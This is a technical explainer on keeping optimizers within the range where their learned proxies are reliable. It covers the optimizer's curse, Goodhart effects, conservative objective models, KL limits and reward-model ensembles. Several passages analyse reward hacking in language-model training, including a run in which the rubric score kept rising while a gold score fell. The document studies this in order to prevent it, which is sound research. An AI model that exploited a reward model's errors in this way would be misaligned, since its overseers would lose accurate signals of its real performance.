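# Pessimism, trust regions and uncertainty penalties for keeping optimizers where their models are reliable

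## Why optimizers leave the region a model knows, and how to choose a safeguard

Pessimism, trust regions and uncertainty penalties restrain an optimizer that works from a learned model of its goal rather than the goal itself. Engineers and machine-learning researchers use them where real tests are slow, costly or dangerous. A chemist looking for a better carbon-capture material cannot synthesize a million candidates, and a company training a chatbot cannot ask people to judge every answer it might give. Both instead fit a model to the measurements they have and search for whatever the model scores highest. The search tends to end on candidates whose scores are too high.

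The quantity the designer wants to maximize is the true objective, and the fitted model that stands in for it during the search is the proxy. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, set out the plainest version of the procedure. Take a fixed dataset of designs x with measured values y, and fit a neural network f̂ that minimizes the average squared difference between its predictions and those values. Then start from some design and repeat the step

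x ← x + η∇f̂(x),

where ∇f̂(x) is the direction in which the proxy rises fastest and η sets the length of the step. After a fixed number of steps, the current x is the answer. The true objective appears nowhere in the loop.

Chatbot training has the same structure. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A training algorithm then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the reward model as a surrogate objective and warns that the language model may drift away from its starting point and exploit the surrogate's weaknesses.

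### How selection turns unbiased error into overestimation

Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate designs, all truly worth exactly 0. The estimate of each design's value has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the designer picks the design with the highest one. The largest of 1,000 such draws averages about 3.2, so the chosen design's value is overestimated by about 3.2 on average.

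The overestimate grows slowly but without limit as the list gets longer. The largest of n normal draws is approximately (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean on average (*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*), which is 3.24 for 1,000 designs and 4.87 for a million. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this overestimate the selection tax and prove that it is at most 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates if the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

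Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It can arise with only a few options and is worst when their true values are nearly equal. In the correction Smith and Winkler published in 2007, choosing among three options that are all worth 0 produces an expected disappointment of 0.85. The figure drops to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart. At three units it is 0.07, because the best option is then chosen 98 percent of the time.

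Overestimation does not always cause harm. In the example, every design is worth the same, so the designer loses nothing by taking the top scorer. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, emphasizes that the decision may be perfectly good even when the naive forecast of its payoff is wrong.

Choosing the highest estimate does harm when the designer knows some options better than others. Suppose we add to the 1,000 a design that is truly worth 2 and has been measured so often that its error is negligible. Some unfamiliar design will score above 2 practically every time, so the maximizer will pick a design worth 0 over one worth 2. The designer can guard against this by subtracting twice the standard error from every estimate before comparing. The familiar design still scores 2, while an unfamiliar one needs a raw score above 4 to beat it, and in only about 3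 percent of trials does any of the 1,000 reach that. The reduced estimate is called a lower confidence bound, and choosing by it is the simplest form of pessimism. It works here because the designer knows how large each error is likely to be, but real designers have to estimate that too.

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior expectation, shrinking the noisiest estimates the most. If the options share a prior, this can change which one is chosen only when the errors differ in size. When the errors are equally large, it corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged.

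### Why large search spaces make it worse

Gradient ascent searches far more widely than a list of 1,000 designs, because it moves through a continuous space, and hardly any point in that space is a sensible design. Trabucco and colleagues describe the valid designs as a thin manifold, a narrow sheet inside a space of many dimensions. Suppose a robot body takes 60 numbers to specify, but workable bodies vary in only 10 independent ways. The data then determine the proxy's slope along those 10 directions. The slope along the other 50 is an accident of fitting, because no measured body lies in those directions to correct it. Gradient ascent follows all 60 slopes at once, so any upward slope among those 50 carries the design off the sheet.

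One of Trabucco and colleagues' benchmark tasks uses a simulated four-legged "Ant" robot with 60 body parameters and a dataset of 25,009 measured bodies. The best body in the dataset scored 0.565 on the benchmark's normalized scale, but the best of 128 designs from plain gradient ascent on the proxy scored only 0.293. On a protein task, where the aim is maximum fluorescence, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES reached 0.054, while the best known sequence scored 0.789.

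In the same experiments, though, unguarded gradient ascent beat the best design in the dataset on five of the seven tasks. It scored 0.518 against 0.399 on an 86-dimensional superconductor problem, so the number of dimensions alone does not predict failure. It also more than doubled the best known score when designing DNA strings of length 8, of which only 65,536 exist, compared with about 10³⁰ strings of length 50, another of the tasks. An optimizer without a safeguard often succeeds, but a designer cannot tell from the proxy score whether it has.

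An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data used to build the model. The well-modeled region is the set of inputs close enough to those data for the predictions to be reliable. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) gives a car-design example of how sharply reliability can fall outside that region. A model of aerodynamic drag had an R² of −18.42 on a family of sedans absent from its training data. Guessing the average every time would give an R² of 0, and at −18.42 the typical error is more than four times the spread of the true values. The average percentage error was only 14.88%, but that is too large for ranking these sedans because their drag values differ by much less.

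The other term, coverage, is how well the dataset represents the inputs that a good solution would use. A hundred thousand measurements of mediocre designs can give poor coverage. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error in this kind of optimization. This is a problem because people run optimizers to find designs better than the ones they have.

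### Overoptimization

Stronger optimization raises the proxy score. The true objective often rises too at first, then starts to fall. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls. When the proxy is a reward model, people usually call this reward hacking.

In a clear example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on rewards from rubrics, or lists of grading criteria, and used a separate "gold" score to stand in for the true objective. In the medical run, the rubric score (the proxy) and the gold score rose together until about step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2 percent. By the end of training at step 600, the proxy had reached 72 percent, the gap between the two had widened from 29 to 44 points, and the gold score was lower than at step 240. In a parallel run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

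How much optimization a proxy can bear depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure optimization effort by KL divergence, which expresses in nats how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the optimized language model with the one before optimization. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) had found that the true reward first rises like the square root of this divergence, K. Aouad and colleagues add the number of human comparisons, M, and prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

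σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among responses and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further movement raises the limit no more. The logarithm is the discouraging part, because ten times as many comparisons buy only about 2.3 more nats of useful movement.

The proof assumes that rewards are independent normal draws, an assumption no real set of responses meets. Still, the predicted shape fitted the results with an R² of 97 to 99 percent when the three researchers trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. This was true whether the optimizer selected among samples or reweighted the whole distribution.

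The formula sets an upper limit, but whether the true objective actually declines depends on how the errors relate to what the search favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of harmless errors, a proxy that overstates every value by the same constant. It still ranks everything correctly, so no amount of selection does damage. The tails of the error distribution matter as well. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors weaken the link between proxy and goal only slowly as the proxy score rises, whereas errors that follow a power law, with rare but enormous mistakes, can make the correlation negative. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the average true value of candidates with ever more extreme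 proxy scores falls back to that of a candidate picked at random, because nearly all of those scores come from extreme errors.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives names to two of the mechanisms described so far. Regressional Goodhart is the statistical effect in the example of the 1,000 designs, where proxy and goal correlate imperfectly and the winner owes part of its score to luck. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the correlation held, as with the robot bodies that slid off the sheet. Correcting for luck does little against extremal Goodhart, because the size of the errors inside the data doesn't predict their size outside it.

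### Three sources of uncertainty

A safeguard that reacts to uncertainty has to measure it, and the available measures respond to different things.

With too little data, many models fit the measurements equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. New measurements in the right place reduce it, and the disagreement among several separately trained models gives a rough estimate of it. Outcomes can also be noisy, so that testing the same design twice gives different results. Repeating the test gives a better estimate of the average, but the next single result stays as unpredictable as before. An optimizer that penalizes this noise as if it were epistemic uncertainty will avoid options with variable results even when they are well understood.

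A model can also be wrong or incomplete in a way that no amount of data fixes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a small example. The true benefit of a dose t between 0 and 1 rises in a straight line to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. When a straight line through the origin is fitted to unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all doses, the fit is excellent, with an R² of 0.96. The fitted line rises all the way, so the optimizer picks t = 1, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the true benefit is 0. Ten such models trained on separate samples would all make exactly the same wrong prediction.

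Agreement between models can mislead even when the model family includes the true model. Most modern methods use regularization, which favors simpler fits and pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues show that this bias recurs when evaluators train a second model on fresh data, so the common practice of checking one model's choice with another does not remove it.

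They also tested the problem at realistic scale, in a simulation of refugee placement where no assignment of refugees to cities could beat a random one. The standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real placement algorithms, obtained the same way, range from 22 to 75 percent. Estimates of this kind therefore could not have shown whether the gains were real. The published gains may still be real, and one of the teams behind those estimates has since established gains by a method that needs no predictive model.

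### Choosing a safeguard

The first question in choosing a safeguard is whether anyone can take new measurements, because the answer determines whether the search should seek or avoid uncertain designs. According to *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a good method seeks out promising but uncertain designs when experiments can continue, since testing them is informative, while offline methods avoid such designs because the dataset is final and they can't learn from a bad choice.

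The choice of safeguard also depends on whether the decision is single or sequential. Choosing a protein is a single decision, while driving a car is sequential because each action changes the situations that follow. A small departure from the recorded behaviour can therefore lead within seconds to states missing from the record. Chatbot training could be treated either way, and Liu and colleagues explain that many methods simplify it to one prompt and one response, with no consequences for later prompts.

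How the optimizer uses the proxy also matters. It may only select among samples from the original source, as in best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Or it may train a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or responses, which can end up producing responses that the original source would practically never have given.

This is why a trusted starting distribution is so useful. *Embedded Agency* observes that if the designer can name a source whose typical output is sound, random draws from it have a low chance of serious error, and nobody has to estimate the error of any particular output. This assurance weakens at a calculable rate as the optimizer chooses from larger batches. If one sample in 10,000 contains a serious error, a batch of 100 includes such a sample at most 1 percent of the time, so the chance of selecting one is also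 at most 1 percent, however bad the proxy. With a batch of 10,000, the bound reaches 100 percent and guarantees nothing. Ma and Zhao prove that the worst case is attainable, because picking the maximum can select exactly the errors that random checks found to be rare.

The table shows which method to try first, given the answers. Several of the methods combine well, and an ensemble penalty can be added to almost any other method.

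| New measurements? | Decision | What the optimizer does | Trusted starting distribution? | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Single | Searches for a design | Not required | Trust-region loop: search near measured points, test, refit, repeat |
| No | Single | Searches for a design | No | Conservative objective model (a proxy trained to underestimate unfamiliar designs), or a penalty on disagreement among several models |
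| No | Single | Selects among samples | Yes | Best-of-N with a modest N |
| No | Single | Trains a policy | Yes | Limit or penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy |
| No | Sequential | Trains a policy | At most the policy that produced the record | Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning |

Three tests apply to every method in the table. The first is how well the method stops drift, meaning whether the true objective still follows the proxy score for the candidates the optimizer picks. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor measure of this. Ma and Zhao prove that a proxy with an R² arbitrarily close to 1 can still select the worst available candidate. Among the 432 fitted models in their experiments, the rank correlation between R² and the value lost through bad selection fell as low as 0.33.

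A second test is how much capability the safeguard gives up. Any method can prevent drift by returning the best design already in the dataset, and a safeguard set too strong has roughly the same effect. Trabucco and colleagues note that an overly conservative model keeps the optimizer from leaving the data at all. The fair comparisons are with that best known design and with the unguarded optimizer, which sometimes did well on the seven benchmark tasks.

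The remaining test is what the method assumes has been modeled. Each of these safeguards measures familiarity using only the variables it has, so it can miss an unmodeled degree of freedom, which is something the optimizer can change that affects the outcome but is missing from the proxy. For example, a drag model fitted to car shapes doesn't include the cost of stamping a panel or the car's behavior in a crosswind. A search can make either one much worse while every shape it visits looks ordinary.

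## Training an objective model to underestimate unfamiliar designs

When nobody can take new measurements, the designer can make the proxy's predictions conservative. Trabucco and colleagues do this with conservative objective models. They still search by plain gradient ascent, but they train the proxy to give low predictions for the designs that gradient ascent would otherwise reach. They adapted the idea from conservative Q-learning, an algorithm for offline reinforcement learning.

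### How the training works

At each training step, the algorithm draws designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current proxy from each one. The endpoints are the designs an optimizer would return if training stopped at that moment, so inflated predictions there would do the most damage. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to lower the predictions at the endpoints and raise those on the dataset, while keeping the dataset predictions close to the measured values. Without the term that raises predictions on the dataset, training would also lower the predictions for familiar designs.

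The training objective, which the algorithm minimizes, is

α(E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]) + ½E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²],

where E_D is an average over the dataset, E_μ is an average over the endpoints, and α sets the weight of the caution. With α at 0 this is ordinary regression, and a very large α keeps the search from leaving the dataset.

A good value of α is hard to find, because it depends on the scale of the objective and the designer has no fresh measurements to tune it with. Trabucco and colleagues therefore rescale the measured values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and solve a constrained problem instead:

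minimize ½E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²] subject to E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)] ≤ τ.

The threshold τ is the largest allowed gap between the average prediction at the endpoints and the average prediction on the data. It was 0.5 for all tasks with continuous designs and 2.0 for all tasks with discrete ones, such as DNA sequences. The algorithm now adjusts α automatically, raising it in proportion to the excess when the gap exceeds τ and lowering it when the gap is smaller. With the paper's step size of 0.01, a gap of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.5 would raise α by 0.01 in one update.

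Once training ends, the search starts from the best design in the dataset, takes 50 gradient ascent steps and returns the last design it reaches. The number of steps matches the number used in training, because a longer search could reach designs whose predictions the training never lowered. The safeguard therefore depends on the optimizer used in training. A designer who trains against gradient ascent and then searches with an evolutionary algorithm, or with much larger steps, may reach designs that the optimizer never visited during training.

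The published account of τ appears to contradict itself. Under the constraint, a larger τ permits a larger gap, so α stays smaller and the proxy comes closer to ordinary regression, which is the less stable method elsewhere in the paper. But the caption for the experiment that varies τ says that larger values make the search more stable, and the main text agrees. An error in the description, or a sign that differs between the equation and the code, could explain the mismatch. Anyone applying the method can avoid the question by recording the gap and α during training. If a change to τ makes the gap smaller and α higher, the proxy has become more conservative, whether τ was raised or lowered.

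### What the loss does to each prediction

A simplified case shows how large the corrections are. Suppose the designs form a finite list and the proxy can take any value at each of them, independently of the others. For a given design, let p_D be its share of the dataset, p_μ the share of climbs that end there, and y its measured value. The part of the loss that depends on the prediction f for this design is

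α(p_μ − p_D)f + ½p_D(f − y)².

The slope of this expression with respect to f is α(p_μ − p_D) + p_D(f − y), and setting the slope to zero gives

f = y − α(p_μ/p_D − 1).

The correction to a design's prediction depends on the share of climbs that end at that design, divided by its share of the dataset. Suppose α = 0.5 and there are only two designs. Design A makes up 80 percent of the data, but only 40 percent of the climbs end there, so its ratio is 0.5 and its prediction rises by 0.25. Design B makes up the other 20 percent of the data, and 60 percent of the climbs end there, so its ratio is 3 and its prediction falls by 1.0.

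These corrections average zero over the data, since 0.8 × 0.25 equals 0.2 × 1.0, and −0.5 over the endpoints. In this simplified case, the average over the data is always zero and the average over the endpoints is never positive. The proxy underestimates what the search finds, on average, and overestimates designs that the search seldom reaches. This calculation treats the endpoints as fixed. In real training, lowering the prediction for B would send later climbs elsewhere and change the ratios.

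A design absent from the data has p_D = 0, so the regression term and the term that raises predictions both vanish, leaving only αp_μf. That expression keeps falling as f falls, so no finite prediction minimizes it. This is the normal case in a continuous design space, because a climb almost never ends exactly on a measured design.

The network's smoothness keeps its predictions from falling to minus infinity, because it limits how much predictions can differ between nearby designs. Suppose the proxy's output can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and an endpoint lies 0.5 units from a measured design with a prediction of 1.5. The prediction at the endpoint then cannot fall below 0.5. The amount of pessimism therefore depends on the network and how long it trains, as well as on α. In the constrained version, α also shrinks once the gap drops below τ, which weakens the penalty on high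 predictions at the endpoints.

The method corrects predictions for the designs its climbs reach, without measuring how unfamiliar those designs are. An unfamiliar design that no climb reaches therefore gets no direct correction. One that climbs often reach gets a large correction even if it is excellent, because the dataset contains nothing that would distinguish a real discovery from an error.

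### What the proof covers

Trabucco and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, if α is large enough, the average prediction over the endpoints is no higher than their average true value. This is weaker than their claim that their models "never overestimate" unfamiliar designs close to the data.

The proof assumes that the true objective changes at a bounded rate and that the proxy can change considerably faster, so that its predictions can fall quickly enough as designs move away from the data. It also assumes that the climbs include random noise, so that any design could be an endpoint. Finally, it assumes that the network behaves like the infinitely wide networks of neural tangent kernel theory, where a small training step changes all predictions linearly, through a kernel that measures how strongly training on one input moves the prediction for another. Real networks behave this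 way only roughly.

Even if every assumption holds, a bound on an average allows large individual errors. If the proxy underestimates nine endpoints by 1 and overestimates the tenth by 5, the average error is −0.4 and the bound holds. A designer who picks the endpoint with the highest prediction could easily pick the tenth. Trabucco and colleagues' bound for the single design that the final search returns includes an added offset that depends on how far that design lies from the other endpoints and how steeply the proxy can change.

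The practical algorithm also chooses α to satisfy the constraint set by τ, rather than to make α large enough for the proposition. That constraint compares predictions only with other predictions. Suppose the endpoints' true values are 2 standard deviations below that of the average dataset design, but the proxy predicts that they are 0.5 standard deviations above it. The constraint with τ = 0.5 holds even though the proxy overestimates the endpoints by 2.5 standard deviations.

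A lower bound on the objective is not useful on its own, because a proxy that predicts minus one million for every design provides one. The method has to be justified by the quality of the designs it finds.

### Results on seven design tasks

The experiments covered a superconducting material, two four-legged robot bodies (Ant and D'Kitty), the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot, a fluorescent protein and two kinds of DNA sequence. On six of the seven tasks, the training data left out the best designs. For Ant, it contained only the 10,004 lowest-scoring bodies out of 25,009. A method that beats the best training design on these six tasks has therefore recovered some of the quality lost by withholding the best designs. A score of 1 corresponds to the best design in the full dataset.

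Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score was the true value of the best one, averaged over 8 trials. On three tasks, a learned model's prediction replaced the true value. Conservative objective models averaged 0.985 across the tasks, against 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. The closest competitors were ensembles, which train several ordinary proxies and maximize either their mean prediction (0.852) or their lowest one (0.829).

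The conservative model's clearest success was on Ant, where the best training design scored 0.565. Plain ascent had ended far below that score, and the two ensembles also fell short, at 0.445 for the mean ensemble and 0.479 for the minimum ensemble. The conservative model was the only method in the comparison to beat the best training design on all seven tasks.

The average of 0.985 makes the lead look broader than it is, because the hopping-robot task has scores well above 1. Trabucco and colleagues report a gain there of about 1.3 times over the next best method, which scored 1.586, so the conservative model must have scored roughly 2.06. On the remaining six tasks, it averages about 0.81, compared with 0.70 for plain ascent and 0.79 for CbAS, an older method that uses a generative model of the designs to keep the search near valid ones. CbAS did badly on the hopping robot, scoring 0.141.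 The conservative model's real advantage over CbAS is that a single network design with almost the same settings worked on every task, including one with thousands of dimensions.

On the three discrete tasks, the method gained little or nothing over plain ascent. Both scored 0.864 on the protein task. On the longer DNA sequences, the method scored 0.699 against 0.695, a difference well within the spread between trials. On the short DNA sequences, a task called TF Bind 8, plain ascent was already safe, so added caution could only lower the score, and the method reached 0.945 against 0.977 for plain ascent.

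The drawback is clearer in the typical design. The table gives the median true value of the 128 proposals for six of the tasks, again averaged over 8 trials.

| Task | Best training design | Plain ascent, median | Conservative model, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopping-robot controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
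| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA, length 50 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the two robot bodies, the conservative model prevented most of the damage that plain ascent did. On the controller, it closed less than a third of the gap between plain ascent and the best training design. On the superconductor and the short DNA sequences, its typical proposal was clearly worse than plain ascent's. On three of the six tasks, its typical proposal was worse than a design already in the training set, so a designer who can build only one candidate should not expect the headline scores. The gap between best and typical proposals was most extreme for the hopping robot, where the best scored near 2.06 and the median was 0.375.

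Plain ascent could do well with a hand-picked number of steps, but its results soon got worse if it continued, whereas the conservative model's results stayed steady. This matters offline because the designer doesn't have the true values needed to choose the right stopping point. On the hopping robot, the conservative model came close to its best result with 55 proposals, while plain ascent needed about twice as many to reach its own lower peak.

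### Later methods for fixed datasets

*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that methods of this kind condition the proxy only locally, and that nobody has shown that the search will go to the conditioned region. The matched number of steps partly answers this objection if the designer also uses the matching search.

Dao and colleagues instead prefer a proxy whose predictions hardly change when its weights do. If many slightly different networks fit the data but disagree elsewhere, an optimizer can exploit the errors peculiar to whichever one the designer trained. The researchers add random noise to the weights and measure the probability that the proxy's average prediction over the dataset moves by more than a chosen threshold. They add this probability to the training loss as a penalty, while a second optimization searches for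 the noise settings that maximize it. The penalty works with many existing optimizers, and they report consistent gains from adding it.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, replace the probability with a worst case, the most that the average prediction can move under any change to the network's weights of length at most ρ. To a first approximation, this is ρ times the length of the gradient of the average prediction with respect to the weights, so training can keep that product below a limit. The search follows a different gradient, that of the prediction with respect to the design. The paper reports improvements of up to 9.6 percent from adding this constraint to existing methods.

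Both penalties track the average prediction over the dataset. That average can stay the same while individual predictions move in opposite directions, and it covers only familiar designs. The 2025 paper proves a bound that extends to unseen designs, but the bound contains a term that becomes small only when measurements far outnumber weights. For Ant, Trabucco and colleagues trained a network with about 4.3 million weights on 10,004 bodies. The motivating argument also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true objective. No setting does so in the previous section's dose example, because the proxy is a straight line and the true benefit collapses at the maximum dose.

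Another approach trains the proxy to rank designs, because finding the best design depends more on getting their order right than on predicting their exact values. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* does this with distribution-aware ranking, which splits the dataset into a top-scoring group and the rest, then trains on pairs of designs, mostly one from each group. About a tenth of the pairs come entirely from the top group, so that the proxy also learns to order good designs. The loss on a pair is zero once the proxy scores the better design at least 0.4 higher. A final rescaling of the outputs lets gradient ascent use its usual step sizes.

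The paper claims to prove that ranking beats regression, but only its bound for ranking includes a term for the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs. Regression on the same data has the same mismatch, so the two bounds are not directly comparable. The regression bound does show why predicting values accurately can be an inefficient way to get the order right. It multiplies the squared prediction error by 8/γ², where γ is the smallest difference in true value between good and bad designs. If γ is 0.1, the multiplier is 800, and even a tiny squared error makes the bound useless.

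In *ROOT*, Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025) train a generative model to turn poor designs into good ones. The dataset has few good designs to learn from, so they fit many smooth functions to it with Gaussian processes, using different settings each time. Each function is a plausible version of the true objective, and they can sample both low-scoring and high-scoring designs from it. The model learns to map the low-scoring designs to the high-scoring ones across all the functions, and they then apply it to the best designs in the real dataset. The approach relies on the true objective resembling the fitted functions. If the data cause the same error in all of those functions, the model learns that error too.

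The next table compares these two methods with the unguarded baselines of 2021. Each score is again that of the best of 128 proposals. The scores come from separate sets of experiments, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 |
| Plain gradient ascent (2021) | 0.293 | 0.874 | 0.518 | 0.977 |
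| Mean of an ensemble (2021) | 0.445 | 0.892 | 0.499 | 0.986 |
| ROOT (2025) | 0.958 | 0.967 | 0.451 | 0.977 |
| Distribution-aware ranking (2026) | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 |

The newer methods beat the conservative model's 0.945 on the short DNA sequences, but plain ascent had already done that. Across the other three tasks, the reported averages imply a mean of about 0.78 for the conservative model, 0.80 for distribution-aware ranking and 0.79 for ROOT. Five years of work have therefore added little to the best-of-128 score on these tasks. The newer methods beat unguarded search most clearly on the two robot bodies, where conservative models had already beaten it. On the superconductor, plain ascent still has the highest score in the table.

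Kim and colleagues frame the search for a good design as combining the probability that a design is valid with the probability that it has the desired value. They note that conservative models, like many gradient-based methods, address only the second. Trabucco and colleagues themselves suggest adding a model of the valid designs, and warn that their proxy can overfit when the dataset is small.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

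All of these methods depend on whether the data contain enough information to find a good design. Good designs are harder to find when they are far from the data. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* proves an upper bound on the probability that a proxy ranks a near-optimal design below a worse one, and the bound grows with the average distance between near-optimal designs and the data. In one experiment, proxies were trained on only the worst 60 percent of designs for the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test problem with three equally good peaks. A regression proxy missed one of the peaks and a ranking proxy recovered all three, but both made larger ranking errors as the test included designs further from the data.

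A growing upper bound shows only that the guarantee weakens, though the researchers take it as an intrinsic limit on offline optimization. Branin is also a smooth function, so it is easier to extrapolate than many real problems. Kim and colleagues point out that in protein design, changing a single amino acid can shift a property abruptly.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects several stronger negative results by Balkanski and co-workers. They studied problems that an algorithm can solve well when it has access to the true objective. The objectives are also PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that a model trained on a reasonable number of samples predicts the objective accurately for nearly all inputs drawn from the same source as the samples.

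The maximum coverage problem is to choose, for instance, a fixed number of clinic sites that together serve as many people as possible. If a greedy algorithm can evaluate the true objective, adding the best remaining site at each step guarantees about 63 percent of the best possible coverage. If an algorithm has only a reasonable number of sampled site choices and their coverage, the fraction it can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, wherever the samples come from.

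Minimizing a convex function, the textbook example of an easy optimization problem, can fail in the same way. For some families of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm can guarantee a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from a reasonable number of samples. In both problems, the location of the optimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the samples contain almost no information about the crucial part of that grouping. They contain enough to predict nearly every other value, so the model looks accurate. No loss function or pessimistic correction can fix this, because the missing information isn't in the data.

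According to Qian and colleagues, a proxy is accurate enough if it is within a fraction β of the true objective at every candidate the algorithm evaluates while it runs on the proxy. The proxy can be inaccurate elsewhere. They prove that this condition gives guarantees for greedy selection in problems with diminishing returns, such as maximum coverage, and for a local search that adds and removes elements one at a time. A version of the condition for gradients gives a guarantee for gradient descent on convex functions.

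The proxy must be very accurate along the path, however. For a greedy choice of 10 elements, the theorem guarantees 65 percent of the optimum when the proxy is exact. An error of 1 percent reduces the guarantee to 59 percent, and an error of 10 percent reduces it to 30 percent, because mistakes can compound from one choice to the next. The path also includes the options that the algorithm considers and rejects, so when it chooses 10 sites from 1,000, the proxy must be accurate in all 9,955 evaluations.

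Conservative objective models train on the designs that the search reaches, as this condition requires. But the condition also requires predictions that are neither too high nor too low, and the conservative loss deliberately makes them too low, by amounts that vary from one design to another. This can prevent a disastrous choice, but if the loss lowers a good design's predicted score more than a mediocre one's, the search may pick the mediocre design.

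Nobody can check the condition from a fixed dataset alone, because it concerns the true values of designs that mostly haven't been measured. Qian and colleagues instead use it to guide a new method, uncertainty-aware gradient-guided trajectory learning. The method links designs in the dataset into sequences of gradual improvement, using a proxy that accounts for its own uncertainty. It then trains a generative model on whole sequences and selects a varied set of candidates from those the model generates. On five tasks from the same benchmark, it had the best average rank of 25 methods, at 3.1. The theorems don't cover this method, so the evidence for it is experimental, and an average rank doesn't show how much better its designs were.

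A designer can also change the problem so that the impossibility results no longer apply. In maximum coverage, an algorithm can achieve a constant fraction of the optimum if the data show which people each set of sites serves, rather than only how many, and the samples meet certain assumptions. A materials laboratory could similarly keep the component measurements behind each overall score. The other option is to set a more modest target. Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose work Qian and colleagues review, measured success against the best of a sampled set of candidates instead of the best in the whole space. A form of ordinary learnability is necessary and sufficient for that goal.

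## Penalizing disagreement among several models

A conservative objective model corrects a single proxy. A designer can instead fit several proxies to the same data and check where they disagree. If five models give one design five very different scores, most of them must be wrong. The designer can use this ensemble disagreement as an estimate of uncertainty and subtract a penalty for it from the proxy score.

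Much of the evidence comes from reward models, the proxies used in chatbot training. The designer trains several on the same human comparisons, puts their scores on a common scale, and combines them into one number per response for the optimizer to maximize. The optimizer doesn't have to change, since best-of-N can rank candidates by the combined score and policy training can use it as the reward.

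### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules. If k models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, the rules are

mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

minimum, or worst case: min rᵢ

mean minus a variance penalty: r̄ − λ(1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

A large overestimate by one model is enough to raise the mean, so the mean is not pessimistic. The minimum is safe as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response. The third rule penalizes disagreement directly, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

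Here is how the rules treat three responses when there are five models and λ is 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | True value | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.52 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B has a higher mean score than A because one model scored it 9. Four of B's scores lie 1.6 below its mean and one lies 6.4 above it, so the variance is 10.24 and the penalty is 5.12. Both pessimistic rules therefore select A, the better response.

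Once C is available, every rule selects it, although it is the worst of the three responses. All five models overestimate it by 3, and because they share this error, it causes no disagreement. No rule that uses only the scores can distinguish C from a response that deserves a 3 from all five models.

The pessimistic rules can also reject the best response. If B's score of 9 were correct and the other models' scores for it were wrong, B would be the best of the three responses, but both rules would still reject it.

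B's penalized score of −2.52 is lower than any score a model gave it, because variance grows with the square of the spread. If the designer subtracted half the standard deviation instead, B would score exactly 1.0, its minimum. Squaring also makes the right λ depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. A λ that suits one set of reward models may therefore be far too strong for another.

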